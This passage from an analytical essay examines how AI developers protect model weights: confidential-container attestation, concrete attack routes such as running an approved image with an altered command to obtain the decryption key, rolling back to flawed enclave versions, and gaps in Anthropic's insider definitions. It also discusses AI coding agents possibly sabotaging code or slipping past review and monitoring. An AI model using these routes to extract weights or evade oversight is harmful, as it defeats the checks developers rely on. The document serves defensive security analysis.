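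The tools for building protected programs have had this kind of weakness before. A 2016 talk at the Black Hat security conference showed that the vendor's website served some of them over an unencrypted connection, so anyone with enough access to the network could have replaced them during the download.

An attacker may also be able to use an old, legitimately built version of the company's software. Suppose version 12 of a model loader has a flaw that lets a request run arbitrary code. The company releases version 13, but the key service's rules still allow version 12. An attacker who controls the cluster starts version 12, which produces a genuine attestation report and receives the key. The attacker then exploits the flaw and reads the weights.

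Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack (an enclave is a program protected by a TEE). To prevent it, the company must withdraw each flawed version promptly. That conflicts with the common practice of keeping recent versions ready for emergencies, when going back to one is often the fastest repair.

*Kettle* (2026) describes the build system that C8s relies on, which runs each build inside a TEE. The hardware signs evidence of the build environment, the inputs and the resulting files, so a verifier can check the signature and compare hashes without repeating the build. Someone who controls the host computer therefore can't alter the result without detection. This is a stronger guarantee than SLSA's signed records provide when they come from an ordinary build service.

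The build can still be a threat, because building a program often means running code supplied by the project. *Kettle* explains that an attested build needs a sandbox to keep the build from interfering with the software that records evidence about it.

This evidence links an image to its source code and libraries, but somebody still has to judge whether those inputs are safe. If a reviewer approves a malicious change, the build system will produce a malicious program with accurate evidence of where it came from. The TEE around the build also depends on chip makers, whom the company already has to trust for the nodes that hold the weights.

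### An approved image with a different command

Nodes can also apply their rules too narrowly. A request to start a container specifies a command, environment variables and files to mount as well as an image, and someone may run more commands in the container later. The table compares what the two designs check.

| Part of the request | Parma's execution policy | C8s with node-level protection |
|---|---|---|
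| Image | Yes, each layer and their order | Yes, the digest |
| Command | Yes | No check described |
| Environment variables | Yes | No check described |
| Mounted files | Yes | No check described |
| Commands run later | Yes | No check described |
| Requests for debugging information | Yes | No check described |

With pod-level protection, the gatekeeping that Asad and colleagues describe also applies to images. The agent in the pod's virtual machine accepts an image if its digest is on a fixed list or if the customer has signed it.

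Suppose the approved image of an inference server contains a Python interpreter, as many do. An attacker who controls the API server requests a pod with this exact image but changes the command. Instead of starting the inference server, the container runs a short Python program that the attacker has put in the command line. The program requests the decryption key and decrypts the weights.

The request meets all three of C8s's conditions for releasing the key, because the virtual machine, the image and their combination are the same as for the real inference server. The attacker's program therefore receives the key. In Parma, the agent wouldn't create the container, because the execution policy doesn't allow that command.

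C8s might still make it harder to send the weights out. It is designed to let a protected component send traffic only to verified destinations, so the program might be unable to contact the attacker's server. But an inference pod has to answer customers, so the attacker could send requests as a customer and receive a piece of the weights in each reply. A limit on outgoing data would slow this down.

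Checking the command isn't enough if the attacker can change the environment variables. Some variables make a program load an extra library when it starts, and the attacker can supply that library in a mounted directory while the image and command remain as approved. C8s keeps secrets out of environment variables, which prevents the control plane from reading them there but doesn't prevent it from adding a variable.

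A smaller image contains fewer components that an attacker could use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty base image and adding only the libraries that the program needs. This would suit a small model loader, but many inference servers are written in Python and need its interpreter.

The missing checks are a weakness in C8s as published, but other designs show they can be added. Parma covers all six rows of the table, and the dstack system of Yang and colleagues attests the command and environment.

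Parma also does not stop the host from replacing encrypted data on a writable disk with an older version, which the virtual machine will accept. This could matter if the protected program stored a list of banned versions there, because the host could restore a list from before the ban.

Its strictness also makes updates inconvenient, and Johnson and colleagues expect some users to want looser policies. An engineer tired of updating the policy might allow the inference server's image to start with any command, which would make the attack above possible again.

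### A test of four confidential container systems

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for flaws in four systems that run ordinary containers inside TEEs (*Characterizing Trust Boundary Vulnerabilities in TEE Container Systems*). Three of them, Gramine, Occlum and Mystikos, use Intel's SGX hardware to protect individual programs. The fourth, Confidential Containers, is the project behind NVIDIA's reference architecture and gives each pod its own virtual machine.

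A protected program still relies on the host for files, network data and other services, and a malicious host can return false results. A tool called TBouncer tests this. One part runs inside the container and makes requests, while another runs on the host, intercepts them and returns manipulated replies. It exercised 88% to 100% of each system's calls to the operating system, and all five virtual devices in Confidential Containers. Each test ran for 2 hours on the SGX systems and 24 hours on Confidential Containers.

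Liu and colleagues report twelve new bugs and three entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In their introduction, they count the three CVEs among the twelve bugs, but in their detailed results they count them separately, as in this table.

| System | Bugs | CVEs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlum | 8 | 1 | Programs could get write access to files that should be read-only |
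| Mystikos | 2 | 0 | Files shared with the host were unencrypted |
| Gramine | 1 | 1 | The host could restore an old or incomplete version of a file |
| Confidential Containers | 1 | 1 | The system did not verify storage that the host attached |

The file flaw in Gramine lets an attacker get around encryption without breaking it. Gramine sometimes writes an unfinished version of an encrypted file to disk. A malicious host can save that version and put it back later. If the file holds a database's settings and the unfinished version lacks the line that requires a password, the attacker can log in without one.

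Liu and colleagues found that the hardware's isolation remained intact but the orchestration control plane could often undermine it. The host could use Kubernetes' standard command-line tool to run any command in a protected container or read its logs. It could also change a container's command, environment variables or mounted files, which are the parts of the request that C8s does not appear to check.

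The researchers also describe an earlier attack on Confidential Containers, in which an attacker started a malicious container in the same protected virtual machine as the victim's container, read the victim's memory and copied it to the host. An attacker who added a container to an inference pod could steal the weights the same way.

Another of their examples needs no malicious image or altered command. Kubernetes numbers the copies of a database, and copy 0 becomes the leader, which accepts changes to the data. A compromised controller could start two copies numbered 0. Both would act as leader, and the data could become inconsistent. This would not expose any weights, but it goes beyond denial of service, which Asad and colleagues say is the most a compromised control plane can cause. A rule that examines one pod at a time would probably miss the duplicate.

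The study is good evidence that encrypted memory alone does not keep the control plane out, but weaker evidence against strict execution policies. None of the twelve numbered bugs is in the orchestration layer. The findings there come partly from reviewing the designs and from vulnerabilities that others had reported. Eleven of the bugs are in the three SGX systems, which Parma, C8s and NVIDIA's design do not use. The study discusses execution policies as a remedy but does not report trying to defeat a strict one. The developers confirmed the risks and have since fixed, mitigated or discussed the examples in the paper.

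### Signing a release or running a cluster

Supporters of the second view can accept that trust has moved and still argue that the move is worthwhile. A control plane handles requests at all hours from engineers, pipelines and its own controllers, so a malicious request is easy to miss. A signer acts only when there is something new to approve. The company can keep the signing key on a device with no network connection, require two people to use it and record every use, whereas very few companies could run a cluster under the same restrictions.

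An attacker could also do less with a stolen cluster credential. In the 2025 cryptocurrency theft, the attackers edited deployments so that new pods would download a backdoor. A node that fully enforced a strict execution policy would have stopped this by refusing the altered command. The same enforcement might have let the malicious LiteLLM packages through, because a company that built its inference server with one of them would have signed and approved the result.

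How much the company gains depends on how often the protected software changes. If the company protects the whole inference server and releases 20 new versions a day, somebody has to approve about 7,300 a year. Two people can't examine that many carefully, so the company will probably automate the signing. The deployment pipeline will then hold the signing key, and the company will have to guard the pipeline as strictly as the weights, which is what the first view recommends.

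A small loader that changes once a month needs only 12 approvals a year, so people can study each one. But in Anthropic's design, the loader also requires signatures on the programs that run on the accelerators. Developers may change these programs often, especially in research, so the company has to count those approvals too.

The first view is right that somebody always holds the power to choose the software, but it matters who holds it and how often they use it. A loader that needs only a dozen careful approvals a year would be much easier to defend than a Kubernetes control plane. For a large inference server with automated signing, attestation still protects against a stolen cluster credential, but a compromised pipeline would be about as dangerous as before.

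### Logs, repeated builds and tests

A public log of approved software would make it much harder to approve software secretly. In an append-only log, each new entry updates a running hash of all entries so far. Anyone who has kept an earlier hash can check that nobody has since changed or removed the entries it covers. If nodes accept only software in the log, anyone who approves a malicious image leaves a permanent record of it.

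C8s has only part of this. Its certificate service shows only the current list of approved images and the previous one, and Asad and colleagues leave a complete log to future work. An attacker with the signing key could add a malicious image to the list, run it, and then publish two more lists without it. After the second, the service would no longer show that the image had been approved.

A developer of secret models could publish only digests, which would reveal how often it releases software but not what the software contains. Somebody would still have to read the log, and they might notice a strange entry only after the weights had been stolen. If nodes rejected every new entry for its first 24 hours, an auditor would have a day to object, but urgent security fixes would be delayed too.

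An auditor can't learn what a program does from its digest in a log. With a reproducible build, two parties can build the same source code separately and compare digests. If the digests match, an attacker could have tampered with the build only by compromising both build environments in the same way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every step has to be reproducible, including compiling the code, building the container image and producing the final package for the TEE. Where this isn't possible, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or using a program that outsiders have already built and checked.

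Reproducible builds need a second builder with access to the source code. An AI company that won't share its code could use a separate internal team with its own machines and administrators, though outsiders would have to trust the company's report of the result. An attested build like Kettle's avoids the second build but relies more on the hardware. Neither method would detect a malicious library that everyone had agreed to include.

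The most direct evidence would come from having testers attack a working system. They would get full administrator rights over the Kubernetes cluster and the container registry, while the nodes held dummy weights. They would try changing commands, adding containers, running old versions and returning false answers from the host. If a skilled team failed after several months, the company would have good reason to treat its control plane as less sensitive than the weights. A successful attack, such as one that changed a single environment variable, would show the company which rule to add.

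Johnson and colleagues measured how much Parma slows down a program but did not report an attempt to break it, and the C8s paper contains no experiments. Liu and colleagues released TBouncer publicly, so other researchers could use it on newer systems. They would need to add tests of the control plane, because TBouncer mainly examines what passes between a container and its host.

A second team should start with no rights over the cluster and try to get a harmless but unauthorised program approved. It could submit a misleading code change, tamper with a library or ask a tired engineer for an urgent signature. If this team succeeded more easily than the first, the company would have moved its weakest point from the cluster to the approval process, and should spend its next security budget on that process.

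## Who counts as having access to the weights

A company that says only a few employees can access its model weights may be counting only those with permission to open the file. That count leaves out the engineers who approve, build or deploy the software that runs alongside the weights. Anthropic's policy is a useful example of how much the count depends on the wording, because the company has published its definition of who has access and its employees have argued about it in public.

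### The insider definitions in Anthropic's 2025 policy

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) includes an ASL-3 Security Standard, which requires the company to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal model weights. The attackers it considers include criminal groups, corporate espionage teams and Anthropic's own employees. A footnote defines a "basic" insider as someone with neither standing nor temporary access to "systems that process model weights", and a "sophisticated" insider as someone who has standing access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promises robust controls against basic insiders but leaves sophisticated ones out of scope.

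"Sophisticated" here describes an insider's access, regardless of skill. The term covers even a careless engineer who can request an hour on an inference server, but not a skilled hacker in the sales department, who counts as a basic insider.

Anthropic's standard does not promise protection against anyone who counts as having access, so the more broadly Anthropic defines "access", the easier the standard is to meet. Until May 2025, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". That month, it widened the exclusion and activated the standard.

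The footnote doesn't define "access to a system". The table applies three possible readings to people who have no permission to open the weights, again assuming an ordinary cluster.

| Job | Access means permission to read the weights | Access means a way into the machines that process them | Access includes the power to change what runs there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster administrator | In scope | Out of scope | Out of scope |
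| Pipeline maintainer | In scope | In scope | Out of scope |
| Container registry administrator, deployments by tag | In scope | In scope | Out of scope |
| Container registry administrator, deployments by digest | In scope | In scope | In scope |

The literal wording seems to exclude the cluster administrator, but they can run commands inside the inference server, so it is hard to argue that they have no access to a system that processes weights. The same wording makes a pipeline maintainer a basic insider because their build servers handle only code, even though they may be able to put a program on every serving node. The registry administrator's category depends on whether other engineers' deployments specify a tag or a digest. A model registry administrator who can use the registry's storage credentials would have access on almost any reading.

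If access means permission to read the weights, Anthropic has promised to stop its cluster administrators from stealing them, which is difficult when they can do it with their normal permissions. If access also includes the power to change what runs, the promise doesn't cover theft by a large part of the engineering staff.

Anthropic's other documents support both readings. Its ASL-3 report lists attackers with "legitimate but limited access" who extend it until they reach the weights, which suggests such people are in scope. But in a non-binding plan from October 2024, Anthropic proposed mandatory review of production code as one way to remove standing, high-privilege access to weights. That proposal makes sense only if someone who can release unreviewed code already has such access.

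### The dispute over cloud staff

Cloud companies run many of the machines that hold the weights of Anthropic's Claude models, so the definition also matters for their staff. Habryka, in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy:

- Anthropic counts corporate espionage teams among the attackers it protects against.
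- Customers can use Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so the weights are probably in many of their ordinary data centres.
- A senior executive at one of these companies could give its own espionage team almost unlimited physical access to the machines.
- A competent team with that access could extract the unencrypted weights.

Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely, and estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. The objection was that Anthropic had promised to protect against a class of attackers, whether or not those attackers were likely to try.

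Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 change, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. It does so only if a cloud company's executives count as "insiders". Habryka had taken the word to mean people who work at Anthropic, and estimated that the wider meaning would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people instead of the 50 to 100 that he and others had expected.

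A second Anthropic employee, whom Habryka calls Holden, defended the wider meaning and pointed to a definition from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. But Holden had taken "sophisticated insiders" to mean people with authorised access to the weights and, even after asking around, wasn't sure why the policy was worded differently. On his reading, the policy does cover attacks by data-centre workers who can reach the machines but aren't authorised to read the weights. Holden's impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against these workers, though he didn't know all the details of how it had vetted its partners' controls, and Habryka doubted that the protection was that strong.

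The two replies are hard to reconcile. A data-centre executive with no permission to read the weights is out of scope under Clinton's answer, as Habryka reports it, but in scope under Holden's. RAND's report on securing weights doesn't settle the question. A commenter who searched it found that its discussions of insiders almost always mention only employees, but that one phrase seems to allow for others.

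People in the discussion also disagreed about whether cloud staff could succeed. One commenter cited the Nitro System, which Amazon designed so that none of its staff can access customers' data, and a review by the security firm NCC Group that found no gaps that would undermine this claim. Habryka replied that there is a long history of exploits by people with unlimited access to the hardware, and that Anthropic's white paper on confidential inference describes protections that most data centres lack. The recent physical attacks on TEEs support this reply when the attacker is a well-equipped team, while the evidence about Nitro is more relevant to a single dishonest operator.

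Managed Kubernetes raises the same question about cloud employees who never touch the hardware. An employee who can alter the provider's control plane may be able to start a pod on a customer's node that holds weights. Restrictions like Nitro's might not prevent this, because the pod would arrive the same way a legitimate one does. Anthropic requires partners that host its models to have multi-party code review and protections against insiders, which would help if the partner applies them to its control plane.

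Another commenter argued that if the exclusion covers a large share of Anthropic's technical staff, Anthropic can hardly be highly protected against organised criminals, who typically hack an insider and use that person's access. This is a good objection even if every engineer is honest. Anthropic could answer it by making accounts harder to steal or by limiting what any one account can do. Limiting accounts would also protect the weights from the account holders themselves.

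### What changed in version 3

Habryka suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for major cloud providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define it. Holden said he would push for clearer wording in the next version.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 took effect in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. But the main text omits the list of attackers in scope and the two kinds of insider, and it doesn't state whether the 2025 exclusions still apply.

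Anthropic also recommends a much stricter standard for the whole industry. Once AI can automate the work of large research teams, a developer should be able to argue that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would gain little help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls or monitoring for everyone up to the chief executive and the most privileged technical employees, which would clearly include cluster administrators. But Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own, so they are a poor guide to who is in scope today.

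For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends, and expects to take, precautions against opportunistic theft, "such as centralized controls on third-party applications and software updates". The recommendation implies that software updates are a possible route to the weights, but it leaves open who should count as having access through them.

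### Ten readers and two hundred others

RAND advises AI developers to authorise fewer people to access the weights. This is sensible, since an attacker could bribe, threaten or hack any of them. But a company can follow the advice without changing who controls its orchestration and deployment software.

Suppose ten employees at a company have permission to read the weights, and another two hundred can approve, build or deploy code that runs alongside the weights.

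| Group | People | What would stop one of them acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who approve changes to the inference server or its configuration | 150 | A rule that nobody approves their own change |
| Maintainers of the pipeline and package cache | 20 | Isolated builds, pinned packages and reviewed build instructions |
| Cluster administrators | 15 | Nodes that refuse unapproved software and commands |
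| Container registry administrators | 10 | Deployments by digest |
| People who can edit the key service's policy | 5 | A second person's approval |

The company already has the review rule for its 150 engineers and requires a second person's approval when one of the ten reads the weights. So it can truthfully say that nobody on its access list can take the weights alone, even though the other 50 people in the table can do so and are not on the list.

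If the company halves the number of readers, the total falls from 210 to 205. If it introduces the other four controls, the number who can act alone could fall from 50 to nearly zero without anyone losing their job. The company would also have to count whoever administers those controls.

A review rule does not stop two people from colluding. Among 150 engineers, there are 11,175 possible pairs. If one of ten designated owners must approve every change to the sensitive files, only 1,445 of those pairs can get a change through. These figures understate the risk, because an attacker with only one account can succeed if an honest reviewer misses a well-disguised change.

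### AI agents that write and review changes

AI agents now do some of this work, so counting only employees leaves them out. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it used the model heavily for coding. It warned that AI models that write a lot of critical code might exploit that access, and rated the overall risk from this model as "very low but not negligible".

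An agent that writes changes has roughly the same power as an engineer who can't approve them, as long as a person reads each change. According to Anthropic's first full risk report, also from February 2026, people review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, including some research code and the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure. A Claude model also checks the code for common errors and obvious security flaws. The unreviewed code may be a small share, but it matters whether it includes any deployment descriptions.

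The power of an agent that reviews changes depends on whether its review counts as an approval. Anthropic said in 2025 that Claude helped with reviews of routine changes, and its February 2026 account describes Claude's check as an addition to human review. An additional check can only make a bad change harder to merge, unless people read less carefully once the agent has passed it. If the agent's approval could replace a colleague's, any engineer who could mislead the agent could deploy alone. In the example, this would raise the number of people able to act alone from 50 to 200.

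If the same model writes and reviews a change, a blind spot could also make it introduce a flaw and then overlook it.

It makes more sense for a company to count accounts, and then check which ones agents can use, than to count agents the way it counts employees. One automated account may run thousands of sessions, and an agent on an engineer's computer may act with the engineer's permissions. Accounts that can only propose changes may belong in the count too, since an unmerged proposal was enough to run an agent's code in Hugging Face's build system.

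Monitoring could catch some misuse. In February 2026, Anthropic said it automatically monitored a large majority of its internal use of Claude Code, its coding tool, and that people audited a small part. But a commentary on the company's next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that offline monitoring, which can't intervene immediately, did not cover all employees or all usage on sensitive clusters. If those clusters include ones that hold weights, monitoring is incomplete where a malicious change could do the most harm.

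Anthropic plans to search its development logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, including "humans as well as AI systems themselves". If the 2025 definitions also applied to AI agents, an agent with permission to deploy to nodes that hold weights could count as a sophisticated insider, and the company's promise would then not cover it.

### What a company could disclose

A developer could publish a few figures that outsiders can compare from year to year:

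- The number of people and automated accounts that can read the weights.
- The number that can change what runs on weight-holding nodes, and how many of them can do it alone.
- The number of those accounts that AI agents can use, and whether an agent's approval can replace a person's.
- Whether the figures include cloud providers' staff, especially those who run a managed control plane.
- How often anyone used emergency access or an exception during the year.

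The company in the example would report ten people who can read the weights and 200 others who can change the software, 50 of whom can do so alone. If the number who can do so alone fell to five a year later, outsiders could see the improvement, even though the number of people who can read the weights might not have changed.

Counting would take work. People can use some permissions to gain others, so the company would have to calculate the figures from its actual access rules. It would probably find some forgotten accounts.

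Exact figures might help an attacker a little, so the company could publish ranges and let an outside reviewer check the details. Anthropic's policy already provides for reviewers who see its risk reports with only legally necessary redactions and publish their comments. But the policy requires such a review only if a heavily redacted report covers a model capable enough to automate AI research, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. In a separate review, roughly once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not how well they worked.

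Anthropic also shares its unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. If those reports gave the exact figures, some of these employees would probably notice that the count had left out their team.
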